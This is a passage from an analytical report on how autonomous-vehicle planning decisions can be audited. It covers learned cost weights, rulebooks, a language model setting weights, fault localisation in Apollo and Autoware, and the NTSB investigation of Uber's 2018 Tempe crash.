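Weights can be learned without going that far. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* keeps nine named terms with one weight each. Its planner is differentiable, meaning software can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the final trajectory. During training, the software compares the planned trajectory with a human driver's and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The data were about 10,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from a public dataset by Waymo, the robotaxi company.

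Seven of the nine weights changed. The main ones were:

| | Hand-tuned | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Speed below or above the limit | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Jerk | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Distance from lane centre | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Heading relative to the lane | 5 | 3.23 |
| Passing a red light | 10 | 10 |
| Closeness to others | 10 | 10 |
| Failures in simulation | 13% | 5% |

A failure is a collision or a departure from the route, and the test covered 100 recorded scenes, so the gap is eight scenes. The other road users in the simulation followed their recorded tracks and did not react to the car.

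The researchers regarded red lights and safe distances as constraints, and fixed the last two weights at a high value instead of letting the software learn them. Engineers therefore don't have to tune the weights for comfort and lane-keeping, but people still set the safety weights.

The learned weights are visible, but reading them as a ranking is misleading. Heading has the largest weight, 3.23, and speed has one of the smallest, 0.055. The planner multiplies each term by its weight, squares the result and halves it. A heading error of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, therefore adds 0.05 to the cost, while driving 10 m/s below the limit adds 0.15. The weights partly reflect such differences in scale, which is why the paper warns against treating them as human priorities.

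### Ranking the rules

Another option is to remove the weights, which Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed in 2019 under the name "rulebooks". Each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it, and engineers put the rules in order of priority. Even a large violation of a lower rule can't outweigh a small violation of a higher one. The order may be partial, so engineers don't have to rank two rules if they see no reason to put one above the other.

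Ranking the rules makes priorities much easier to read and argue about. A regulator who knows nothing about units can still object that staying in lane ranks above leaving room for cyclists. In the parked car example, if closeness ranks above delay, the autonomous car waits, and there is no flip point to calculate.

But the car also waits if the closeness of passing is only 0.01, so engineers have to set a threshold for when closeness counts as a violation. Setting it requires the judgement that used to go into choosing the weights, and the threshold is as exposed to perception errors as the one in the earlier example. The planner still needs another way to break ties between rules that have equal rank or no fixed order.

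Apollo's design already resembles a crude ranking of requirements. The planner applies its constraints first and uses weights only to choose among the trajectories that satisfy them. Its code suggests that an explicit order is most useful for the few requirements that should never be compromised, and that comfort and progress will probably still need to be traded off.

### Letting a language model choose the weights

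Martinez-Baselga and colleagues keep the weights but use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to set them. A passenger types a request such as "I'm feeling dizzy". The model receives the request with a description of each cost term, some rules of thumb and the current settings. It outputs an interpretation of what the passenger wants, then six whole-number weights and a target speed, and finally a non-technical explanation of the change. The passenger sees only the explanation. If the passenger approves it, the planner applies the weights. Otherwise, the model tries again.

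The researchers ran eight requests through the same simulated lane merge. The weights moved in sensible directions, but the driving did not always match. According to the model's explanation, the car would turn more gently and avoid sudden acceleration for the dizzy passenger. But its average steering rate was 0.67 radians per second and its average acceleration 0.25 m/s², compared with 0.62 and 0.22 after the passenger felt better and asked for normal driving. "Be conservative" produced an average acceleration of 0.28 m/s², the same as "We are very late, please be quick".

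Martinez-Baselga and colleagues conclude that requests for comfort lowered acceleration and steering rates, but their figures for these requests contradict that. The differences are small, and the paper gives no measure of how much results vary between runs. Even so, a passenger who approved the explanation would have had no way to notice the discrepancy.

An engineer reading the weights could also be misled. The weight on collision risk is set to 5 both for the dizzy passenger and for the one who is very late. The software then divides each of the six weights by their average and multiplies it by a constant, which is 100 for risk. This makes the risk weight 86 for the dizzy passenger and 115 for the late one. But the late passenger's weight on keeping up speed rises much more, so risk counts 44 per cent less relative to speed than it does for the dizzy passenger, and the higher risk weight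 doesn't necessarily mean a more careful car.

The most serious failure came in a harder scene, where the car had to join a main road from a ramp and another driver would not give way. This time the model worked from a written description. In one description, the car had already merged safely and faced no immediate risk of collision. When the researchers used the resulting weights from the start, before the merge, the car hit the other vehicle, even though the fixed penalty for a collision probability above 5 per cent was in force throughout.

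The crash was hard to foresee from the whole-number weights, which were the same as those for normal driving in the earlier scene except that the penalty on acceleration was 3 instead of 5. The researchers traced the crash to the false description, and the car merged safely when they switched descriptions at the right moment. On a real road, a person or a perception system would have to time that switch correctly.

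GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. A current model would probably choose better weights, but its explanation might still not match what the weights do. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge doubts about the reliability of such explanations and say they have not resolved them. As a safeguard, passengers can ask for further changes during the ride, but by then the car is already driving with the new weights.

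## Apollo and Autoware: tracing failures to a setting

Cost weights are only some of the numbers engineers can adjust in Apollo. Version 7.0 has 1,114 configurable settings, including 222 for planning, 183 for prediction and 171 for perception. All of them are public, so an outsider could in principle trace a crash to the setting that caused it.

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, tested how hard it is to trace a failure to a setting, using 144 simulated accidents. Of these, 128 involved Apollo and 16 involved LAV, a research system that won a 2021 driving competition in the CARLA simulator. The accidents came from earlier research in which testers searched for situations that made the software fail. Feng and colleagues kept the cases that ended in a collision or an emergency stop and sorted them into 12 types, three of which account for 116 of the 144 accidents.

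### How the search works

In one type of accident, Apollo reaches a junction, mistakes a slow-moving car for a stationary object and hits it.

1. Replay the accident. The software uses the recorded positions of all the vehicles to rebuild the last 30 seconds in a simulator.

2. Change the surroundings. The software leaves Apollo's settings alone and alters other vehicles, traffic lights or the weather until the accident disappears. It prefers small changes to objects that are close to the car and in front of it. In this example, raising the other car's speed from 0.98 to 1.2 m/s was enough. This step identifies the object that triggered the crash, and also produces a nearly identical drive without one.

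3. Compare the messages. Apollo's modules constantly send each other messages. The software compares the messages from the two drives field by field and looks for the moment when the difference jumps above the usual noise. Here the control messages diverged at 7.1 seconds, when the crash happened, the planning messages at 7.0 and the prediction messages at 4.5. The perception messages never did, so prediction became the suspect.

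4. Search that module's settings. The software restores the original surroundings and looks for the smallest change of settings that prevents the accident. The car must drive as before until it reaches the scene, because otherwise the easiest way to prevent any crash would be to keep the car from moving. In the example, the answer was to lower the speed below which Apollo treats an object as stationary, from 0.99 to 0.50 m/s.

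The third step makes the search practical because none of the four main modules holds more than a fifth of the settings. When Feng and colleagues skipped it and searched all the modules by brute force, they found no responsible setting within 12 hours. An engineer who knows the code would start with better guesses, but an outsider with the full list of settings and a working simulator could easily spend a day on one crash without finding the setting that caused it.

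### The settings it found

The method found a setting for 10 of the 12 types of accident. Six of the 10 were on Apollo:

| Accident | Setting | Original value | Changed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a slow car that it takes for a stationary object | `still_obstacle_speed_threshold` | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Stays behind two stopped cars despite having room to pass between them | `obstacle_lat_buffer` | 0.60 | 0.20 |
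| Turns left and hits an oncoming truck | `kMinOvertakeDistance` | 10 | 40 |
| Goes ahead of a left-turning car and hits it | `yield_distance` | 5 | 2 |
| Wavers between overtaking and yielding, then brakes too late | `kOvertakeTimeBuffer` | 3 | 2 |
| Hits a truck that is sliding on a wet road | `kADCSafetyLBuffer` | 0.1 | 1.0 |

None of these six settings appears to be a cost weight. Feng and colleagues traced two of them through Apollo's code. `yield_distance` helps set the point where the car plans to stop for another vehicle, and `kADCSafetyLBuffer` widens the area where the planner checks whether an obstacle overlaps its path. Judging by their names and the accidents, the other four seem to be either thresholds or buffers (fixed margins of distance or time). LAV's settings were all thresholds.

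This fits Apollo's design, which applies rules and limits before the weights. However, the search method may also favour thresholds and buffers. It measures the size of a change by adding the number of settings changed to the total difference between their old and new values, apparently without rescaling them. Moving `obstacle_lat_buffer` from 0.60 to 0.20 therefore scores 1.4. Raising a weight of 1,000 by 10 per cent scores 101, although it may affect the driving less. Changing weights that the search passed over might have prevented some of these crashes.

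The values in the table are easy to read, but their effects can be surprising. Raising Apollo's `yield_distance` can prevent the car from yielding, though someone who wanted it to yield more cautiously would probably do just that. The setting moves the planned stopping point back towards the car, so a large value can leave too little room to brake. The planner then rules out yielding, and the car drives on. When Feng and colleagues raised the value from 5 metres to 10, the car still crashed. At 2 metres, the stopping point was far enough ahead for the car to stop.

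An auditor who read only the configuration files would probably also miss some of these numbers. Three of the six names begin with "k", which in C++ usually marks a constant in the source code.

### Preventing a crash and explaining it

Changing a setting can prevent a crash that the setting didn't cause. The sliding truck is the clearest example. Widening the safety buffer from 0.1 to 1.0 metre made Apollo stop in time, but Feng and colleagues noticed that even a buffer of zero should have been enough if the planner had located the truck correctly. They found that the code treated the truck as pointing along its path, when it had actually slid round on the wet road and its body stuck out into Apollo's lane. When they changed the code to use the truck's actual heading, Apollo stopped with the original buffer, which showed that the larger buffer had only compensated for a fault in the code.

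LAV's settings show the same problem with a learned component. A neural network uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the car should brake, and the car brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. In one accident, a red truck that looked a little like a red light raised the estimate to about 0.2, and the car stopped in a roundabout. In another, LAV reacted to the wrong traffic light, and the search raised the threshold to 0.9 to prevent the stop. With that setting, the car would drive through a real red light if the network put the probability at 0.8. The threshold is easy to read, but changing it can't correct the mistake, which was in the network.

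In an earlier study, *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues tested a simple planner with three adjustable settings at simulated junctions. After each collision, they went back two seconds and tried up to 100 combinations of settings, which avoided 241 of the 511 collisions. Apollo has 222 planning settings, so there is a good chance that changing at least one of them would prevent any given crash, whatever the cause. Feng and colleagues reduce the risk of blaming a setting that didn't cause the crash by requiring that the change be small and that the planner's approach to the scene stay the same, but the sliding truck case met both conditions.

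Sometimes a crash can be traced to a setting. In one collision that Nishiyama and colleagues examined, the planner checked only a fan-shaped area in front of the car. The vehicle ahead stopped in a bend, outside that area, so the car began to brake but then accelerated into it. A wider angle should have prevented the collision, though the researchers caution that it could also change how the car drives elsewhere.

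Feng and colleagues tested for such side effects with 200 slightly altered versions of the original drives. Every changed setting gave a higher success rate than the original. But these drives closely resembled the accidents, so they don't show what a one-metre buffer would do on an ordinary narrow street. Feng and colleagues warn that the buffer could make the car stop for vehicles at a safe distance. They say their tool can help engineers fine-tune a setting but not fix it, and that a person still has to read the code to understand the accident.

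The method failed on two types of accident, and in both there was no setting to find. Feng and colleagues attribute them to missing features. In one type, other vehicles hit Apollo from the side or from behind while it stood still. In the other, LAV had no feasible route to its destination and wandered into kerbs or vegetation. An auditor reading a list of settings could easily overlook a missing feature, because nothing on the list is wrong.

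The method also needs a system made of separate modules to trace an accident to a module or a setting. With an end-to-end network, it can still identify the object that triggered the accident. This limitation supports Bagnell's case for building a system from separate parts.

### One blocked lane, two diagnoses

Researchers can disagree about a fault even when they agree on the setting. Apollo did not pass the two stopped cars although it had enough room. Moving one of the cars by 5 centimetres got Apollo going again. Feng and colleagues prevented the blockage by reducing the sideways buffer from 0.60 to 0.20 metres.

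Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, studied a similar blockage, with two obstacles entirely outside the lane, and also traced it to `obstacle_lat_buffer`. They compared the code that ran when the planner failed with the code that ran in a similar successful case. This narrowed the search from 400,000 lines to 53, including the check for whether the car had enough room.

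But they attribute the problem to the buffer being fixed, not to its particular value. If they are right, setting it to 0.20 is a poor repair. Apollo would get past these two obstacles but might drive too close to others that need more room, such as a parked car whose door could open. A better repair would make the buffer depend on the situation, but that would be harder to audit because there would no longer be a single number to read.

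### Faults in the planner and faults in its inputs

To trace a failure to a setting, you first need to know which module failed. The main tool that Wan and colleagues built finds it by replacing modules with perfect substitutes in a simulator. The simulator has the true position of every object, so it can supply perfect perception, prediction and localisation (the car's estimate of its own position). It can also move the car exactly as planned, which amounts to perfect control. If the car still breaks a rule with all of these in place, the planner is at fault. If it doesn't, the tool substitutes the other modules one at a time. It can't substitute the planner, because nobody has a perfect one.

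Look's simulated crashes, 131 of which remained unexplained, needed this kind of test. Wan and colleagues tried it on eight real Apollo bugs, seven of them in planning. The test identified the right module and message every time, in 17 minutes or less. Experienced members of the team commonly needed half a day or a whole day to understand one recorded drive by hand.

The method assumes that only one module is at fault, and it depends on ground-truth data from the simulator. After a crash on a real street, investigators must reconstruct the true positions from whatever evidence survives. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still describes it as difficult to link a failure directly to one module's output at a particular moment.

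*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that looks for faulty code instead of faulty settings. It compares what Apollo's code does at each step with the behavior described in the documentation. In one example, a car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle when it had room to overtake, because Apollo's prediction module had wrongly forecast that the vehicle would get in the way. A filter was discarding good forecasts for nearby vehicles whenever a certain distance fell below a threshold. The developers kept the threshold but added a condition so that the filter applied only to forecasts of a lane change. A search restricted to settings could at best have changed the threshold, not added the condition.

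Zheng and colleagues tested the tool on nine real bugs in Apollo. For seven of them, it listed the faulty class (a unit of code that groups related functions) among its first five suggestions, but its first suggestion was right for only two. The sample is small, and the researchers say reproducible public bugs of this kind are scarce.

### What developers changed

The history of an open-source project shows which faults its developers found and how they fixed them. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,331 fixes in Apollo and in Autoware, another large open-source driving system, which accepts more outside contributions. The researchers collected changes up to November 2023 that altered a single file and contained words such as "fix" or "bug". Two of them, both contributors to the two projects, independently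 labelled each fix by its cause, symptom, module and type of repair. Their agreement, corrected for chance, stayed above 80 per cent.

| | Apollo | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes examined | 338 | 993 |
| Share of labels: path planning | 9.2% | 27.3% |
| Share of labels: configuration and environment | 7.2% | 7.4% |

The percentages understate how many fixes concerned planning, because they are shares of labels and one fix can have several. The path-planning label appears 548 times in the planning modules, which is 41 per cent of all the fixes if no fix has it twice. Chen and colleagues attribute Autoware's higher share to its larger planning module and its many outside contributors, so the higher share doesn't mean that its planner is worse.

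The study classifies planning repairs mostly by manoeuvre, with 98 for avoiding obstacles, 88 for stopping and parking, 76 for speed and 60 for lane changes, so it can't show how many fixes changed a weight or a threshold. A repair to obstacle avoidance could be reducing a buffer from 0.60 to 0.20 or rewriting the whole avoidance routine.

The configuration figures don't isolate changes to planner settings either. Configuration fixes occur in every module and are especially common in perception. They also exclude constants in the source code, which researchers might have counted among the 84 changes to data values or the 123 changes to existing conditions. The closest measure is parameters stored outside the source code, which account for 7.3 per cent of code-level labels for Apollo and 5.9 per cent for Autoware. By contrast, flawed logic was a root cause about 880 times. Developers seem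 to have spent far more effort on rewriting rules than on correcting numbers in settings files.

The location of the planning fixes supports the same conclusion. Autoware's behaviour path planner, which handles manoeuvres such as changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, accounts for 51 per cent of them, and its behaviour velocity planner for 18.5 per cent. The component that smooths the car's speed, which is the closest of the three to Apollo's speed optimiser, accounts for 5.5 per cent. But developers may adjust a weight to improve the ride without calling it a bug fix. The keyword search would miss such changes, so bad weights could be more common than these figures suggest.

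The bigger problem for an outsider is that developers seldom explain their changes in the repositories, so it is clear that a line changed but often not what the car had done wrong. Wan and colleagues searched 9,711 merged changes to Apollo for bugs that had made the car break a driving rule, and managed to reconstruct only six. Almost none of the changes came with a clear account of the bug, its symptoms or how to trigger it.

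### Incidents with driverless haul trucks

Engineers inside a company have the logs as well as the code. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied 12 past incidents involving the software of driverless haul trucks that Volvo Autonomous Solutions runs commercially at quarries and mines. The software team is assigned incidents from simulations, test tracks and customer sites. For each of the 12, a group of AI agents received the incident report, the truck's recording and the code from before the repair.

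In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, a forbidden drop-off. When the team repeated the run, the truck sometimes drove onto the edge. The person who reported the incident had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control for lacking hysteresis (separate switch-on and switch-off points that keep a system from flickering between two states). The hysteresis was actually missing from the search for undrivable terrain. The truck ran this search only below a certain speed, so the brief excess had switched it off and hidden the edge. An AI agent working alone accepted the reporter's theory and missed the fault, which was found by one of the agents in the group, who had not seen the theory.

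Another fault involved a time limit. During a rollover test, a safety check stopped a truck that was tipping out its load on a slope because it detected too much tilt. After a remote restart, the truck finished tipping at the same angle. The restart had created a new safety check, which reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and the truck finished tipping before that happened.

Neither repair changed a cost weight, which matches the Apollo results. But the researchers chose the 12 incidents for their variety, so the sample can't show how common each kind of fault is.

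The group of agents named a file that the real repair had changed in 10 of the 12 cases, at a typical cost of $8.69 per incident. The single agent did so in eight, at 94 cents per incident. Explaining the faults was harder. Two engineers from the team responsible for the driving software compared the group's three best explanations for each incident with the known repair. One engineer accepted at least one explanation in nine cases, the other in only four. In three cases the agents had named the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted their explanation of the fault.

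## Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe: hand-written rules under investigation

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise, but her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* examines the software, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the whole crash.

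The two reports describe the car's decision rules in unusual detail but mention no cost weights, so the case is evidence about hand-written rules and thresholds, not weighted sums.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The woman was crossing from the car's left to its right, away from any crosswalk. When the radar first detected her, she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The car's records show how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

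| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternates between the two above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
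| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph on impact. The operator grabbed the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

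By then the planner had slowed the car slightly for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to the woman.

### How the software predicted her path

Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and from a goal that depended on how the software classified the object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane.

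Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history. The woman's class kept changing, so the software repeatedly treated her as a new object, although its sensors had followed her across several lanes. When her class briefly stayed the same, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane as traffic would.

The software assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This led to a bad plan 1.5 seconds before impact, when the woman was partly in the car's lane. The planner decided to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan was no longer possible.

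The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their observed speed and direction while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

The NTSB states in one passage that the software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly because she wasn't at a crosswalk. Elsewhere in the report, it describes rules that use crosswalks to assign goals, but none that use them for classification. The lack of a goal for people crossing outside a crosswalk was a real gap, but it probably mattered less in this crash than the loss of her tracking history.

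### A one-second delay before braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or jerk beyond 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it started what Uber called action suppression. It held back the braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.

Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist, and without the delay the car might have braked or swerved violently for no reason. The NTSB accepts that a short delay may be reasonable from a technical perspective in a system still under development.

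But the delay relied on an attentive operator, and the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. At 43 mph the car covers about 19 metres in a second.

If the danger remained after the delay, the software checked whether braking within the same two limits could prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed the system to brake at the maximum just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

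The rules defined an emergency as a situation that braking within the limits couldn't resolve. A second later the car would be closer to the hazard, so braking within the same limits would be even less likely to work, unless the hazard had moved or the software had misjudged it. Anyone who had the rules could therefore have worked out on paper that a genuine emergency with a distracted operator would usually lead to an alert and a gentle slowdown.

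A cost function could have dealt with false alarms by weighing them against collisions. Let $p$ be the probability that the hazard is real, $H$ the harm of hitting it, and $F$ the harm of braking hard for nothing. If braking would prevent the collision, it has the lower expected cost when

$$pH > (1-p)F$$

If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of hitting someone, $p$, is above about 0.1 per cent. Uber's timer did not make this comparison. Once started, it delayed braking by one second whatever the value of $p$.

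The weighted version might also have failed, because the unstable classification could have produced a poor estimate of $p$, and engineers worried about false alarms could have set $F$ too high. It would have been harder to audit than the one-second timer, because a reader can see immediately that the timer means a second without emergency braking.

### What the braking limits allowed

Because the limits are published, an outsider can estimate how much each one mattered. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach a braking rate of 7 m/s². The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so even without the delay the car could not quite have reached its maximum permitted braking in time.

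The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman at that point. These are rough impact speeds for immediate braking, ignoring any lag in the brakes:

| Response at 1.2 seconds | Speed at impact (mph) |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 |
| Immediate braking, jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 31 to 35 |
| Immediate braking, jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 22 to 23 |

Removing the suppression rule's delay alone would have lowered the impact speed by only 4 to 8 mph, depending on how much the car was already braking for its turn. Raising the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, as Uber later did, would have lowered it by roughly another 10 mph. The jerk limit may have affected the impact speed more than the suppression rule did, though the rule is the most startling part of the design.

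The car could also have braked harder than Uber allowed. Uber's limit was 7 m/s² (0.71 g), while police tests found that the car could average 0.92 g on that road.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake module could not prioritise between two sets of commands.

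Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, the standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

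### Rules and unstable classification

The software lost far more time before the emergency rules applied than during the suppression delay that followed. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and took 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger. The suppression delay then took another second.

By the same rough arithmetic, a car at that speed needs about 41 metres to stop within Uber's two limits. Uber's car still had that much room slightly more than two seconds before impact. If the software had correctly predicted the pedestrian's path by then, the planner could have stopped the car without an emergency manoeuvre.

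The planner therefore failed in two of the ways that the parked-car example illustrates. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, it received a false prediction that the woman would stay out of the car's way. After that, thresholds and a timer prevented it from braking hard.

Unstable classification and hand-written rules both contributed to the false prediction. If the software had steadily classified her as a pedestrian, it would have kept her history and could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, even under the old rules. If it had kept her history despite the changing class, the prediction step could have used several seconds of her steady movement across the road. Either change might have been enough to correct the prediction. The rule that discarded her history didn't cause the classification errors, but it made them much more damaging.

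The investigation explains the rules well but the classification errors poorly. According to NTSB, the software combined lidar, radar and camera data using a priority scheme that favoured some sensors and more recent observations. Neither report determines whether the alternating classifications came from this scheme or from object recognition. NTSB says only that identifying objects is challenging for any such system. This matches Bagnell's concession that an audit may show what a perception system got wrong but not why.

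### Whether Uber could have foreseen the crash

Uber's software had no goal for jaywalking, although the company knew that people often cross roads away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to handle jaywalking pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

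The location also offered some reason to expect pedestrians. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing there. The city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along that stretch on one day in June 2018, though a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. In a statement attached to the NTSB's final report, the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place".

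A review of the written rules could have revealed the missing goal, the lack of an alert when suppression began and the weak response to a real emergency. Predicting that the software would keep reclassifying a woman with a bicycle at night would have required tests with realistic sensor data. But even without that prediction, a reviewer could have asked why the software discarded an object's history when its class changed.

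Uber's rules were readable, but this was of little use because nobody had the job of checking what they implied together. The failure was organisational, because the self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management.

### The repairs and the replay

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed most of the rules involved:

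| Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|
| One second of suppressed braking in an emergency | No suppression |
| Jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | Jerk limit of 20 m/s³ |
| No maximum braking just to soften a collision | Maximum permitted braking even if the car will still hit something |
| Tracking history discarded when the class changes | Tracking history kept |
| No goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks | Crossing the road is a possible goal |
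| Volvo's emergency braking off during tests | Volvo's emergency braking on |

Uber shortened the suppression period in stages, testing the effect, before removing it. It also changed its radar frequency to stop the interference and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority. These repairs show an advantage of explicit rules, because engineers could change each one directly and say exactly what they had changed.

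Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 metres. Uber said the software also predicted that she would cross and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, which prevented the collision in the replay.

The replay doesn't show which repair worked. According to the NTSB, the new software also contained other changes. The new software classified the pedestrian correctly from much further away, so the replay didn't test whether keeping the tracking history would have compensated for unstable classification. It didn't test the new emergency rules either, because a car at that speed can stop within 88 metres by braking at about 2.2 m/s², well below the old braking limit.

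Uber also reported that removing suppression had caused no increase in false alarms or needless hard braking. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45, so it can wait longer before deciding whether a hazard is real. The false alarms that led to the rule might have returned at higher speeds.

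### Evidence supplied by Uber

Outsiders can now follow the crash almost second by second, but only because a federal agency investigated a death. Its final report appeared 20 months after the crash. Investigators could identify the rules that mattered, which supports the view that hand-written rules are auditable, but the public learned of them too late to object.

Uber supplied the records of what the software had detected, classified and planned, and the playback that investigators used to build the timeline. It also ran the simulation of its own repairs. The chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a Volvo adviser were both members of the agency's vehicle automation group.

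The NTSB could check some of the data independently because Volvo's built-in modules had also recorded the car's movements. Investigators confirmed that the two sets of records agreed. The modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the woman, so investigators could not use them to confirm the most important part of the timeline.

The reports contain no sign that Uber withheld anything, and the records it supplied were damaging to the company. But an audit that depends on a company's cooperation is fragile. After a crash in 2023, Cruise, another robotaxi developer, failed to tell regulators everything its engineers knew.

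### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. She had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on that trip. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and didn't look up until about 1 second before it. The agency calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

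The agency also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

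The agency did not cite any software rule in its statement of probable cause, but in its separate findings it criticised the limits on emergency braking, the decision to switch off Volvo's system and Uber's handling of the software's known limitations. It reasoned that experimental software will fail, so safety depends on the safeguards around it. That is a sensible way to judge a test programme, but it makes the official cause a poor guide to how much the planner's rules contributed to the crash.

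### The recommendations since 2019

The agency can recommend changes but can't impose them. Most of its recommendations to regulators after the crash remain open, according to NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, which it updated in April 2026, while NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the dates of the closed ones:

| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
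|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Evaluate those assessments and the safeguards in them | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require test applications with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have experts review applications before granting permits | Open, awaiting response |
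| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt such a process | Closed December 2020 |
| Uber's self-driving division | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

The association only had to inform and encourage the states, and another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving division. The closed recommendations therefore don't show that the states adopted the process or that Uber's repairs worked over time.

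In a letter to the agency, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the assessments mandatory. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way forward. NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) replied that this approach lets manufacturers define safety for themselves. When the Tempe report came out, 16 developers had published a voluntary assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

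Even mandatory assessments might not have exposed Uber's rules. NHTSA's guidance calls for summaries of 12 areas, including how the vehicle detects and responds to objects, but doesn't require a list of thresholds or timers. The application recommended for Arizona would probably have been more useful, because developers would have to explain in it how they will prevent crashes or reduce their severity. That would have given a reviewer a reason to ask what the car does when it can't avoid a collision.

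NHTSA has since required some crash reporting, but Consumer Reports' 2026 *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* warned that companies can still redact potentially critical details of an incident.

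## Cruise's 2023 crashes: what engineers knew and regulators were told

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), recalled its driving software twice in 2023, first after a collision with a bus that hurt nobody, and then after a crash in which a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The public record of the second crash is unusually full because Cruise (2024) released a review of its conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent as an appendix.

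### The articulated bus

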